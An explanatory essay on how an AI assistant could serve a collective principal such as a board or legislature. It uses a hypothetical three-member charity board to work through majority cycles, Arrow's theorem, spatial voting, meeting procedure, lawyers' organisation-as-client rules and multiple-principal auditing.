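# Aligning AI to a Collective Principal That Lacks a Single Will

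## Serving a body instead of a person

Most AI assistants take instructions from one person at a time, but an assistant can also work for a body, such as a legislature, a company board or a committee, whose members decide things together and often disagree. Aligning an assistant means getting it to act as the people it works for want. Disagreement makes this harder with a body than with a person, and a more basic problem is that the body may have no single preference for the assistant to find out and follow. Economists and political scientists studied this problem well before AI, in work on how shareholders control managers and how legislatures control the agencies they set up, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from that work.

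Ruth, Omar and Lena make up the board of a hypothetical housing charity, whose yearly grant can fund only one of four plans: (A) repairing the flats it already owns, (B) building new ones, (C) lowering the rents, or (D) refitting its office. The board has an AI assistant that can place orders and send letters in the charity's name. One morning Ruth asks it to hire roofers, Omar asks it to put down a deposit on a building site, and Lena asks it to write to the tenants announcing lower rents. Nobody asks for plan D.

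The assistant can't do all three. It could obey the first message, the last, or the most senior member, but each choice would mean deciding who runs the charity, which nobody asked it to do. Waiting for a vote is often the best solution, but a vote may not show what "the board" wants. Even when each member's preferences are consistent, the board can have a majority cycle, in which one majority prefers X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X.

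### Who the principal is

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. *Delegation under anarchy*, an essay by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues on why states hand tasks to international organisations, also requires that a principal be able to both grant authority and take it back. Under this test, the US Congress is the president's principal if it authorises the president to design environmental regulations on its behalf and can revoke that authority when it dislikes the result. The power to remove a president through impeachment does not by itself make Congress the principal.

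Suppose the charity's rules let only the board as a whole appoint the assistant or switch it off. By this test the assistant's principal is the board, not Ruth, Omar or Lena individually. Ruth's message about the roofers then has roughly the same authority as advice from a well-placed friend.

A board in that position is a collective principal. Anesi and Buisseret (2022), in *The Politics of Collective Principals*, use a definition from the political scientists David Lake and Mathew McCubbins, in which the members first "come to a joint decision (according to some rule)" and then make "a single contract with an agent". Legislatures, international organisations and interest groups fit this description.

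An agent has multiple principals when several people each instruct or reward it separately. Bernheim and Whinston analyzed the economics of this arrangement in *Common Agency* (1986). Their examples include a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and finance vice-presidents, and a firm that pays tax to a state and a federal government with different aims. Each principal offers its own rewards without consulting the others, and the agent responds to the total, which can leave the principals worse off than if they had cooperated.

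Ruth, Omar and Lena are three principals if the assistant acts on each member's messages as they come in, but a single principal if it acts only on what the board resolves. The difference depends only on how somebody configured the assistant.

Scholars disagree about who counts as a principal. Hawkins and colleagues object to applying the term to everyone who can affect an agent's incentives, because nearly any two people who deal with each other would then be principal and agent, usually in both directions. On their usage, donors, party leaders and journalists can influence a legislator, but only the voters are the legislator's principal. For AI, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the term more broadly, including the people a system affects as well as its developers and users. The narrow usage suits a board better,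 because a board's rules usually state who may appoint and dismiss. But it leaves out the charity's tenants, so an assistant could serve the board faultlessly while the board treats them badly.

### Three worries and a reply

In 1991 the political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins set out three worries about collective principals, which Anesi and Buisseret quote. The first is "social choice instability". A majority of the charity's board might choose repairs on Monday, and a different majority might replace them with new flats on Tuesday, though no member has changed their mind. An assistant that hired roofers on Monday would then have to cancel them. The second is that a collective principal "may be unable to announce a single preference". The board may have no ranking of the four plans that a majority supports at every step. The third is that some members "may strategically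 manipulate the decision-making process". Omar might get to word the motion, or he might vote against a plan he quite likes because it threatens the one he likes best.

These worries reinforce one another, because if majorities go round in a circle, some rule or person has to stop them, and whoever controls the stopping point has a good deal of control over the result. More generally, Congress is a "they", not an "it", a line Anesi and Buisseret take from the political scientist Sean Gailmard.

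Five years earlier, Bernheim and Whinston had argued in a couple of sentences that when principals act collectively, it is appropriate to treat them as a single entity. Their example was the stockholders of a public company, who disagree about what the firm should aim at. Institutional procedures nonetheless guarantee a collective decision about the managers' pay, so the ordinary theory of one principal and one agent still applies.

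The remark is more reasonable than the worries suggest. It requires only that the stockholders have a procedure for reaching a decision, even if they don't share a preference, and companies and parliaments have such procedures. Many managers and civil servants cope with working for divided bodies. On this view, Kiewiet and McCubbins were asking for an announced preference when a resolution is enough for an agent to act on.

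It is less clear whether an AI assistant can serve a collective principal, because it may need more from its principal than a manager does. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the manager already has aims, and the principals steer them by offering payments that depend on results. LaCroix argues that an AI system has no inherent values to steer, only the objectives that people program into it. That is probably overstated, since systems pick up tendencies in training that nobody chose. Still, an assistant is supposed to get its purpose from the people it serves, and a decision about pay doesn't give it one.

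The gap shows up as soon as the board gives the assistant any latitude. Hawkins and colleagues say an agent has discretion when its principal states a goal and leaves the means to the agent, as when a commander tells a lieutenant to take a hill but not how. Suppose Ruth and Lena pass a resolution for repairs, Ruth because the roofs leak and Lena because she wants to stop the building site. Then the roofers double their price. Ruth and Lena share no goal that the assistant could use to decide whether to pay the higher price, shop around or drop the plan. Faults also become harder to identify. Hawkins and colleagues call it slippage when an agent shifts the outcome away from what its principal prefers and towards what the agent prefers. Because the board has no preferred outcome to measure from, Ruth could sincerely accuse the assistant of slippage and Lena could just as sincerely deny it.

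Bernheim and Whinston also took the procedure as given. In Anesi and Buisseret's model, which they describe as a first step towards a formal theory of collective principals, a group repeatedly makes joint offers to an agent and can also rewrite its own rules for choosing them. Roughly, each member has a favourite offer on a scale and likes the others less the further they lie from it. This guarantees at least one offer that no group with the power to replace it would want to replace, so the instability that worried Kiewiet and McCubbins is absent from the start. Even so, the power to decide ends up with a single member. The model leaves open what happens to a body whose majorities cycle. The case for treating such a body as one principal has to rest on its particular procedure, including how much the procedure settles and who gets to operate it.

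### Where legislatures and boards use AI now

Parliaments already use AI widely, though much of the reported use serves individuals within them. Preliminary figures in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) put the share of parliaments using AI at 88%, and use is often informal and undeclared, according to the IPU. In the United States, both chambers of Congress have approved chatbots for official work, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawmakers and staff use them to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. The House of Representatives set out to offer Microsoft's Copilot to a limited number of staff in each office, as Axios reported in *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The Senate memo that 404 Media published in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for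 Use* similarly lists drafting, summarising, briefing and research. In these congressional cases the assistant serves one person or one office, so two senators on opposite sides of a bill can each use the same chatbot to draft an amendment without it having to choose between them.

Samruk-Kazyna, the state holding company that owns much of Kazakhstan's oil, uranium and railway business, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that a neural network named SKAI had become an independent member of its board of directors, with voting rights. SKAI can vote on strategic and financial decisions, according to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025). Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that SKAI joined on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of seven meetings that year, and that the board decides by simple majority. The company's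 *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI. The four with the title of independent director are all human, so SKAI no longer seems to be classed as independent.

A system that votes as a member of a body does a different job from one that serves the body. SKAI's vote adds an eighth opinion to those of the seven human directors rather than carrying out what they want. If the seven split four to three over a proposal, SKAI can make the result five to three or turn it into a tie.

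Samruk-Kazyna also uses the same system for service work, which blurs the line between serving the board and being a member of it. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes SKAI as a platform that analyses the board's decisions back to 2008, and the company aims to take up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI contributed a set of procurement figures at its first board meeting, as a company secretary might. According to the same notice, it can also generate recommendations on every agenda item. A system that briefs the directors and then votes alongside them can influence the outcome in two ways, and the briefing may well have more influence than the vote.

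The arrangement may not last. Kazakhstan's president ordered an overhaul of the company on 1 December 2026, weeks after investigators detained its chief executive on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, as Smolina (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*. Ruth, Omar and Lena's assistant serves a board with three votes and has no vote itself.

### Five questions for any design

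An assistant needs a way to turn what the members want, or say they want, into action. It might wait for formal resolutions, compute a result from the members' rankings, or draft a compromise and ask them to approve it. Such designs can be compared by asking five questions. Most of the questions are based on Kiewiet and McCubbins's worries, and the last comes from the requirement that a principal be able to take authority back.

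1. Does it always return an answer? Some designs go silent exactly when the members disagree most. Silence has consequences too, because whatever is already in force then stays in force.
2. Does the answer hold? An answer holds if the members who dislike it cannot simply overturn it at the next opportunity. The roofers would like to know this before they put up scaffolding.
3. Who gains power over the outcome? It may be the chair, the member who words the motion, or a member who can block. It may also be the assistant, if it drafts the options or breaks the ties, or the company that trained it.
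4. Does misreporting pay? Misreporting is stating a false preference in order to get a better outcome. If Omar can gain by ranking Lena's plan last when he really puts it second, the assistant ends up working from a false picture of the board.
5. Can members check what the assistant did? The right to dismiss an agent is worth little to people who can't tell whether it followed the rule they gave it.

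We can apply these criteria to the crudest design, an assistant that obeys the latest message from any member. It always has an answer, but the answer lasts only until somebody else writes in. Whoever sends the last message before the order becomes final has the power, so the members would soon learn to wait. None of them needs to lie about what they want, and a log of the messages is enough to check the assistant's work. Omar and Lena would never have agreed to an assistant that obeys only Ruth, even though it has an answer whenever she gives an instruction, the answer holds until she changes her mind, she has no reason to misreport what she wants, and the log is just as easy to read.

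## How consistent members produce a cycling majority

Ruth, Omar and Lena each rank the charity's four plans from best to worst, and all three rankings are reasonable. Ruth thinks the charity should look after its existing buildings before taking on anything else, and she puts lower rents last because they would be hard to reverse. Omar wants homes for people on the waiting list, then help for the tenants, and doesn't care about the office. Lena puts the tenants first and thinks a building site could ruin the charity.

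| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A (repairs) | D (office) | B (new flats) | C (lower rents) |
| Omar | B (new flats) | C (lower rents) | A (repairs) | D (office) |
| Lena | C (lower rents) | A (repairs) | D (office) | B (new flats) |

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, use the same pattern of rankings in an example with three voters. Four plans make six pairs. If each member votes for whichever plan of a pair stands higher in their own ranking, the votes go like this:

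| Vote | For the winner | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against A | Omar, Lena | Ruth | C wins 2–1 |
| B against C | Ruth, Omar | Lena | B wins 2–1 |
| A against B | Ruth, Lena | Omar | A wins 2–1 |
| D against B | Ruth, Lena | Omar | D wins 2–1 |
| C against D | Omar, Lena | Ruth | C wins 2–1 |
| A against D | Ruth, Omar, Lena | nobody | A wins 3–0 |

Lower rents beat repairs, new flats beat lower rents, and repairs beat new flats, so the board has a majority cycle. It has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Each member's preferences are consistent, but a different pair of members forms the majority in each vote, so the three results need not be consistent with one another.

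Suppose the board tells its assistant to carry out whatever the latest majority wants, and the assistant starts on repairs. Omar and Lena would both rather have lower rents, so they tell it to lower them. Ruth likes lower rents least of all the options, so she offers Omar her vote for new flats, and together they outvote Lena. Lena can't stand the building site and Ruth never much wanted the flats, so they agree on the office. But all three members prefer repairs to the office, so the assistant goes back to the roofers it cancelled. The cycle can then start again, because whatever the assistant is doing, at least two members would rather it did something else.

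Three majority votes, all sincere, were enough to move the board from repairs to the office refit, even though every member prefers repairs.

The board could tell the assistant to stop after a fixed number of votes, but then whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result. If the board votes between two of the plans A, B and C, and then between the winner and the third, the third plan wins.

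### Arrow's theorem and the ways round it

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that replacing majority voting with another rule means giving up another desirable property. In its usual form, his theorem concerns rules that combine the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. With at least two members and at least three options, no such rule can meet all five of these conditions. For each condition, the last column gives a rule that drops it and keeps the other four.

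| Condition | What it requires | A rule that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of individual rankings. | Majority voting, used only where all options lie on one scale |
| Consistent group ranking | The group ranks every pair, and if it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z. | Ordinary majority voting |
| Unanimity | If every member prefers X to Y, so does the group. | A fixed list that the assistant's developer wrote in advance |
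| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how members rank those two. | Adding up Borda scores |
| No dictator | No single member's ranking always prevails. | Obeying only Ruth |

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) treats Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, of which the board's cycle is an example. Any rule that meets the theorem's other conditions must turn some combinations of rankings into a cycle. D'Antoni proved this for members who are never indifferent between two options, and Livson and Prokopenko extended the proof to members who sometimes are.

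The independence condition is the least obvious of the five, but the board's rankings show why it matters. A plan earns one Borda point each time a member ranks it above another plan, so Ruth's ranking gives repairs three points, the office two and new flats one. Over all three members, repairs win with 6 points, followed by lower rents with 5, new flats with 4 and the office with 3. Every member prefers repairs to the office, yet repairs win only if the office is on the list, because without it the other three plans tie at 3 points each.

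It is debatable whether that is a serious fault. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, argues that nobody has adequately justified the independence condition, and cites experiments in which almost all the participants rejected it. A Borda count does use real information, because where a member ranks a plan among the others is a rough sign of how strongly they feel about it. But without independence, anyone who can add an option that has no chance of winning may be able to change the winner, which matters if the assistant draws up the list.

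The theorem does not cover rules that use information beyond rankings, such as how strongly members feel, or rules that return a lottery instead of a ranking, but these rules have other problems.

### When every option lies on one scale

Cycles don't arise when all the options lie on a single scale and each member has a favourite point on it, liking other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Suppose the board has agreed to lower rents and only has to decide by how much. Ruth wants a 5% cut, Omar 10% and Lena 20%. Omar and Lena will vote for 10% over any smaller cut, and Omar and Ruth will vote for it over any larger one. Omar's figure beats every other because Omar is the median member, with as many colleagues on one side as on the other. Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects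 of Choice*, trace the general result to the economist Duncan Black.

The four plans don't fit on a scale like this. As Miller (1992) observes in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, when preferences are single-peaked, each member's least favourite option lies at one end of the scale. Among repairs, new flats and lower rents, Ruth puts lower rents last, Omar puts repairs last and Lena puts new flats last. All three plans would have to be at an end of the scale, which has only two ends.

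This works even if Ruth and Lena want very different rents, as long as they agree on which options lie between which others. But in practice, a question may soon involve more than one scale. If Lena offers to accept a smaller rent cut in return for a bigger repairs budget, the board is deciding on rents and repairs at once.

### Policies with more than one dimension

Now suppose the board chooses two amounts together, one for repairs and one for cutting rents. Each combination is a point on a graph with two axes. Each member has a favourite point and prefers combinations closer to it.

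A median line is a line across the map with no more than half of the members' favourite points on either side. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, state a condition that the economist Charles Plott and others worked out: no majority can defeat a point if, and only if, every median line passes through it. With an odd number of members, this requires an unlikely symmetry in which one member's favourite is at the centre and the others pair off on exactly opposite sides of it (*Spatial Voting (Multiple Dimensions)*, lecture slides). Five members arranged like the spots on a die satisfy the condition, but nudging one corner spot off its diagonal breaks it. For three members, all the favourites must lie in a straight line, which is close to having a single scale. If they form a triangle, then for every point on the map there is another that a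 majority prefers.

If we reflect the current policy in the straight line through Ruth's and Omar's favourite points, the reflection is exactly as far from each favourite as the current policy is. A point just short of the reflection is closer to both, so Ruth and Omar will vote for it, however far it takes the board from what Lena wants. If the current policy was on the same side of the line as the centre of the triangle, the new one is further from the centre. Omar and Lena can then outvote Ruth in the same way.

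Suppose the three favourites form an equilateral triangle and each is 2 units from the centre. Starting at the centre, one pair's vote can move the policy almost 2 units out. A second pair can then move it to almost 3.5 units from the centre, and the third pair to almost 5.3, more than twice as far out as any member's favourite. A real charity's budget would eventually limit this movement, but in the geometric model further votes can keep moving the policy outward without limit.

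McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if every point on the map loses a majority vote to some other point, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other and back. That proof assumed members judge policies by distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached nearly the same conclusion from much weaker assumptions, mainly that preferences vary without sudden jumps and that no two members have the same preferences, even within a small part of the map. The chain can also end at a policy that every member likes less than some available alternative, as the charity's route to the office refit did.

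McKelvey showed where a series of majority votes could lead, but did not predict where it would. To get there, someone who knows everyone's preferences has to put the right proposals in the right order, and the members have to vote each time without thinking about what comes next. People have often read these results as proof that majority rule is chaotic, which the lecture slides rightly call a common misinterpretation.

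Feld and colleagues add that moving outwards is harder than moving inwards. They show this using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre is roughly the middle of the membership, and its radius, r, measures how far the members' positions are from the symmetry that would make one point safe from defeat. If a policy starts at distance d from the centre, k votes can't move it further out than d + 2kr, but two votes are always enough to reach any point closer to the centre.

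A path that comes near the outer limit has to swing back and forth across the map, more widely each time, and members might well notice the swings. If rules or habits keep each new proposal close to the current policy, moving outwards is harder still. Feld and colleagues give an example with a yolk of radius 1 and steps of no more than 6 units. At a distance of 10, the furthest a single vote can move outwards is less than a third of what it would be without the restriction, and at a distance of 30 it is a tenth.

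This is more reassuring when the yolk is small compared with the spread of opinion. Feld and colleagues expect it to be small in most bodies, and probably to shrink as members join. But in the triangle above, the yolk has a radius of 1, half the distance from the centre to each member's favourite. In Grofman and Feld's example of nine members spaced evenly around a circle, the ratio is about a sixth. A parliament can probably count on a strong pull towards the centre, but the pull is much weaker for a board of three. If the board must choose among four separate plans, there may be no plan near the centre.

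Mackie describes laboratory experiments in which researchers assigned people favourite points and rewarded them according to how close the group's decision came to their point. The decisions fell around the centre, even where theorists had predicted chaos. When Bianco and colleagues reanalysed these experiments in 2006, the "uncovered set" correctly predicted 93% of the outcomes. The uncovered set contains each option that beats every other option, either directly or by beating something that beats it. For the charity, it consists of repairs, new flats and lower rents. The office is excluded because it loses to repairs, and the only plan it beats, new flats, also loses to repairs.

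### How often real bodies cycle

The political scientist William Riker thought that cycles were almost everywhere. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) summarises his *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) as arguing that we seldom notice cycles because we seldom have reliable information about people's full rankings. Riker concluded that the will of the people is an illusion, and that voting can do no more than control officials.

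Part of the case rested on calculations that assume every ranking is equally likely. With three members and three options, there are 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle. The chance grows with the number of options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a proof for language models, where the options are the many possible answers. The proof divides the answers into small separate groups, each with a fixed chance of containing a cycle. As the number of groups grows, the chance that none contains a cycle shrinks exponentially. But this counts any cycle, including one among answers that nobody would choose, and a body can have cycles low in its ranking and still have a clear winner.

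Mackie replies that real rankings aren't random, because people live in the same world and want some of the same things. Cycles are most probable when all rankings are assumed to be equally likely. If rankings depart even slightly from that assumption, the probability of a cycle falls as the number of voters rises. Mackie thinks cycles among mass voters are absent or trivial, and cycles in actual legislatures are "empirically undemonstrated".

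Mackie is almost certainly right about mass voters. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries to reconstruct how voters ranked the parties or candidates. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but it vanished when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Among all 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates, they found 5 cycles. They argue that cycles are rare because voters judge parties largely by how far away they seem on a left–right scale, so few people put the middle party of any three last. Cycles become very unlikely even when preferences are only roughly single-peaked.

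Boards are different because they have few members and their options may not line up from left to right. There is also much less evidence about them. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports an earlier survey by Adrian van Deemen that found cycles in 9% to 10% of 265 collective choices, but van Deemen noted that few studies had looked at committees, boards or cabinets. Kurrild-Klitgaard also reports a study by Malthe Munkøe of how local parties in Denmark chose mayors after the 2009 elections, which found probable cycles in four of 97 cases. That may be the closest available comparison to a board, and it suggests that cycles are uncommon but that a body meeting every month for years could expect some.

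One of the best-documented parliamentary cases comes from Sweden. In 1931 the First Chamber had three choices about the Karolinska hospital in Stockholm: build it as planned, build the first stage and consider sharp cuts to the rest (the cheaper plan), or not build it. Not building beat the cheaper plan by 46 to 41. The full plan then beat not building by 54 to 16, with 80 members absent or abstaining, and became the chamber's decision. The chamber never voted on the full plan against the cheaper one. Bjurulf and Niemi (1978) examined the votes and the debate in *Strategic Voting in Scandinavian Parliaments* and concluded that the cheaper plan would have won by 47 to 37, which completes the cycle. The full plan came last in the voting because it was the committee's proposal, and if not building had come last, it would have won instead.

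The missing vote depends partly on 17 members. Bjurulf and Niemi had to infer from speeches which of the two hospitals these members preferred. Nine of them were Conservatives, and if all nine preferred the full plan, the plan would win by 46 to 38 and there would be no cycle. Bjurulf and Niemi admitted that this was conceivable, but thought their own reading at least as likely. There is still a cycle if the nine split evenly. It's a good case, though someone as strict as Mackie could still refuse to count it.

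Voting records may also show few parliamentary cycles because parliaments seldom vote on more than two options at once. Bjurulf and Niemi found only 46 such votes among about 1,000 Swedish roll calls between 1925 and 1938, and only one among almost 1,000 in Norway. Somebody had usually reduced the options to two before the vote, and a single vote between two options can't reveal a cycle.

Some cycles in voting records are artificial, created by strategic voting. In 1934 the Swedish Social Democrats wanted the largest of three budgets for the state telephone and telegraph company. Most of them voted for the smallest budget against the middle one to eliminate the middle one, and the largest eventually beat the smallest. The votes formed a cycle, although the middle budget could probably have beaten either rival in an honest vote. Bochsler (2009), in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*,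 suggests that strategic voting may also explain a cycle in a 2004 Swiss cantonal referendum. An assistant that asked every member for a full ranking would find cycles that two-way votes hide, but it would have the same difficulty telling real cycles from artificial ones.

Riker's claim was too strong, but the risk for a board depends a good deal on what it is deciding. The risk is probably greatest when members are dividing a fixed sum among their own projects. Any two of three members can defeat an equal split by dividing the third member's share between themselves, and the third can then win one of them over with a better offer. Mackie accepts that the theory predicts instability here, but he notes that some legislatures settle the matter by giving everyone a share, perhaps because members care about fairness. The charity can't do that if its grant will fund only one plan.

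### Why losers might want a cycle

The political scientist Nicholas Miller (1983) argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that cycles can be good for a democracy. Theorists of pluralism had praised loyalties that cut across each other, so that opponents on one issue are allies on another, because they thought such loyalties kept democracies stable. Theorists of voting had condemned essentially the same conditions because they make majority choices unstable. Miller suggested that the instability of the choices helps to keep the system stable. People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result and keep participating if a different majority might reverse it later, and in a cycle there is always such a majority.

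In the 1992 paper Miller gives a short proof of part of this. If one member is on the winning side in every two-way vote, the majority's ranking is the same as that member's, which has no cycle. If a member is on the losing side every time, the majority's ranking is the reverse of that member's, which has no cycle either. So wherever there is a cycle, every member wins some votes and loses others. On the charity's board, Ruth and Omar are each on the winning side in four of the six votes and Lena in five. If Lena had the same ranking as Ruth, the cycle would disappear and the assistant would have clear instructions, but Omar would lose every vote on which he disagreed with the other two, for as long as the board lasted.

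Mackie thinks Miller cannot claim both that cycles give losers hope and that results stay near the centre. If cycles can carry policy anywhere, losers can hope to win, but so can any extreme minority, and arbitrary results would upset more people than they consoled. If members who think ahead keep the results near the centre, losers on the fringes have little to hope for. Mackie adds that coalitions can change without a cycle. When five members are arranged like the five spots on a die, the one in the centre can form a majority with any two of the others, and all six of these coalitions choose the same policy.

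This is a strong objection to Miller's account of large electorates. It applies less to a small board like the charity's, where repairs, new flats and lower rents are each somebody's first choice and none is extreme. Even there, Miller's argument doesn't require the assistant to keep changing course. Grofman and Uhlaner distinguish a stable outcome, which people don't immediately try to overturn, from a stable system, whose rules people are willing to accept. The roofers need this year's decision to hold, and Omar needs to know he has a real chance of winning the vote on next year's grant.

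## Taking instructions only from formal decisions

Long before AI, councils, companies and clubs had to instruct secretaries, managers and lawyers even when their own members disagreed. They usually solved this by agreeing on what counts as an instruction. Only a recognised act of the body counts, normally a vote at a properly called meeting. Anything else a member tells the agent is advice or conversation. Under this rule, Ruth can write to the charity's assistant about roofers as often as she likes, but it won't hire them until the board votes to do so.

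### How a board acts

Many American boards and societies follow *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual of meeting procedure that Henry Robert first published in 1876. Whoever calls a meeting gives every member notice. Enough members must attend to make a quorum. For a board, that is a majority unless its own rules set another number, so two of the charity's three members are enough. Somebody then makes a motion, which is a proposal that the members can vote for or against. The members debate it and vote, the chair announces the result, and the secretary records an adopted motion in the minutes as a resolution. The minutes cover what the body did and leave out most of what people said, so an assistant that reads them gets the decision without the arguments.

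Notice of meetings matters a good deal when majorities cycle. Suppose lower rents are in force, and Ruth and Omar plan to replace them with new flats. Lena can't outvote them, but if she knows about the meeting, she can come and propose repairs to Ruth, which she and Ruth both prefer to new flats.

Company boards work similarly. Rasmusen (2004) describes how shareholders, who can't act for the corporation themselves, give authority to a board, which passes some of it to officers. The directors hold that authority as a group, so a director who signs a contract alone normally doesn't bind the company unless the board approved it or the company let outsiders believe that the director could sign. The second exception matters for an assistant because if it obeys Ruth and sends the roofers an order from the charity's usual address, the charity may have to pay for a roof that its board never chose.

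The law can be stricter when people hold a power jointly without being a board. In *Robbins v. Horgan*, Hammond (1906) had to decide whether paying one of two agents with a joint power of attorney counted as paying the people they represented. The judge reasoned that the two were a single agent and that neither had any power alone. A board's rules are looser because they let a majority act for everyone, so the board can decide things over an objection, but it can also cycle. If every change needed all three votes, the only switch the charity could make among its four plans would be from the office to repairs.

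Many company statutes also let directors act without a meeting if all of them sign a written consent. On a three-person board, two signatures usually aren't enough, even though two votes would carry the motion at a meeting, because the third director would have had no chance to argue.

### People who already work for divided bodies

Many American cities have an elected council that sets policy and a professional manager who carries it out. City charters typically forbid individual council members to give orders to the manager's staff, though members can still make inquiries. The council as a whole can direct or dismiss the manager. An engineer who gets calls from seven council members about seven different streets can refer every call to the manager.

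Lawyers have a more detailed version of this rule. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, which states adopt with their own changes, the client of an organisation's lawyer is the organisation, not its directors, officers or shareholders. In the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, the organisation acts "through its duly authorized constituents", and the lawyer must ordinarily accept their decisions even when these look unwise. If the lawyer knows that an officer is breaking the law, or a legal duty to the organisation, in a way likely to injure it substantially, the lawyer normally refers the matter to a higher authority in the organisation, if necessary to the highest one that can act for it, which is usually the board.

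The versions differ on what happens if the board itself insists on something clearly illegal. A North Carolina lawyer may resign, and may reveal only what the ordinary confidentiality rule allows. The ABA's own text, reprinted in IADC's *Materials for PLR Presentation*, lets the lawyer also reveal whatever seems necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organisation. An assistant would need some exception of this sort too. It should never act without a valid resolution, but it should still refuse to carry out some valid resolutions.

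Lawyers also have to explain whom they represent when a director's interests conflict with the organisation's. According to an ABA opinion summarised in Ezel's *ABA 2025-01-08*, this is meant to keep the director from mistakenly relying on the lawyer. The lawyer may not advise the director on self-protection, beyond suggesting a separate lawyer. If Omar asked the charity's assistant how to avoid removal from the board, it could reasonably reply that it represents the charity and suggest that he find his own lawyer.

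Rule 1.13 is a good model for a charity, where it is clear who has final authority, but it is less useful for a legislature. Under the comments to North Carolina's version, a government lawyer's client might be an agency, a whole branch of government or the government itself, and the comments don't specify which. An assistant to a parliament would face a similar question if a committee and the full chamber passed conflicting resolutions.

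Agency law also covers people who don't form a body. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses how far the law of human agents can guide the use of AI, and draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. Under the Restatement, two or more people can appoint the same agent as "coprincipals" in one matter, as two neighbours might hire one surveyor. Coprincipals have no quorum or vote unless they agree on one, so they may have no way to resolve conflicting instructions into a single instruction. An organisation with legal capacity can also be a principal in its own right. An AI system has no such capacity and can't be an agent in this legal sense, so these rules apply to the charity's assistant only by analogy.

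Lawyers in the US House of Representatives' Office of the Legislative Counsel write bills for any member who asks, whatever their party, and stay neutral on the policy. They can help members who oppose each other because a draft changes nothing until the House votes for it. A secretary who both drafted motions and paid the group's bills could draft for any member, but would need a formal decision before paying.

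### When members go to the agent separately

If a board has no such rule, its members soon become multiple principals. Bernheim and Whinston distinguish two ways this can happen. Several parties may each choose the same agent, as manufacturers do when they share a sales broker, or they may all try to influence someone who already has the power to make a decision that affects them. The charity would be an example of the second if its assistant took orders from each member.

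Bernheim and Whinston picture each principal as cancelling out the others' offered payments and then choosing the total package he or she wants the agent to face. The bidding settles when no principal wants to change the total. Whatever the agent ends up doing, the total package is the cheapest one that would get the agent to do it. Principals generally lose by not cooperating when they can't observe the agent's actions and that lack of information would leave them worse off even if they cooperated fully.

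The part about payments applies only loosely here, because the charity doesn't pay its assistant. The cancelling out applies directly, since Omar can call off the roofers and Lena can call off Omar's deposit. The difficulty of seeing what the agent is doing also applies. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, showed that this difficulty can hurt principals even when they don't disagree.

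In Gailmard's model, one agency carries out a project for two principals, such as congressional committees. Both want it done cheaply. They can see the final cost, but not how much of it the agency could have avoided. Either can pay for an audit that may reveal this to both. Each then offers the agency its own incentives.

Suppose the information is worth two hours of work to each of two principals, and an audit that is certain to succeed takes three hours. The audit is worth four hours to them together, but neither will spend three hours to gain two. If it took one hour, one of them would do it, and if it took five, it wouldn't be worth doing. They check too little only when the audit takes between two and four hours. On a board of three, the range is two to six hours.

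Going without the audit hurts multiple principals more than it would hurt a single overseer. Two principals can do as well as one if they know how much of the agency's cost was avoidable, but if they don't, their separate incentives get less effort out of the agency than a single principal with the same information would get.

Gailmard proves that making audits more likely to succeed widens the range of costs at which the principals audit too little. A more reliable audit is worth more to the other principal, but the principal deciding whether to run it ignores that benefit. More reliable audits can even leave the principals worse off overall. Suppose the information is worth 100 to each of two principals, and each audit costs 21 and succeeds 69% of the time. A second audit is then worth slightly more than 21 to the principal who runs it, so both audit, and their joint gain after costs is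 about 139. If the success rate rises to 71%, a second audit is worth slightly less than 21, so only one principal audits and the joint gain falls to 121.

This is a theoretical result, and in the model the problem disappears when checking takes very little effort or a great deal. Members may also have private reasons to check. Gailmard's example is a legislator who gets publicity from exposing waste, and on a divided board, those who lost the vote may have a reason too. If Omar opposed the repairs, he will probably read the roofers' invoices carefully, though he may look harder for some faults than for others.

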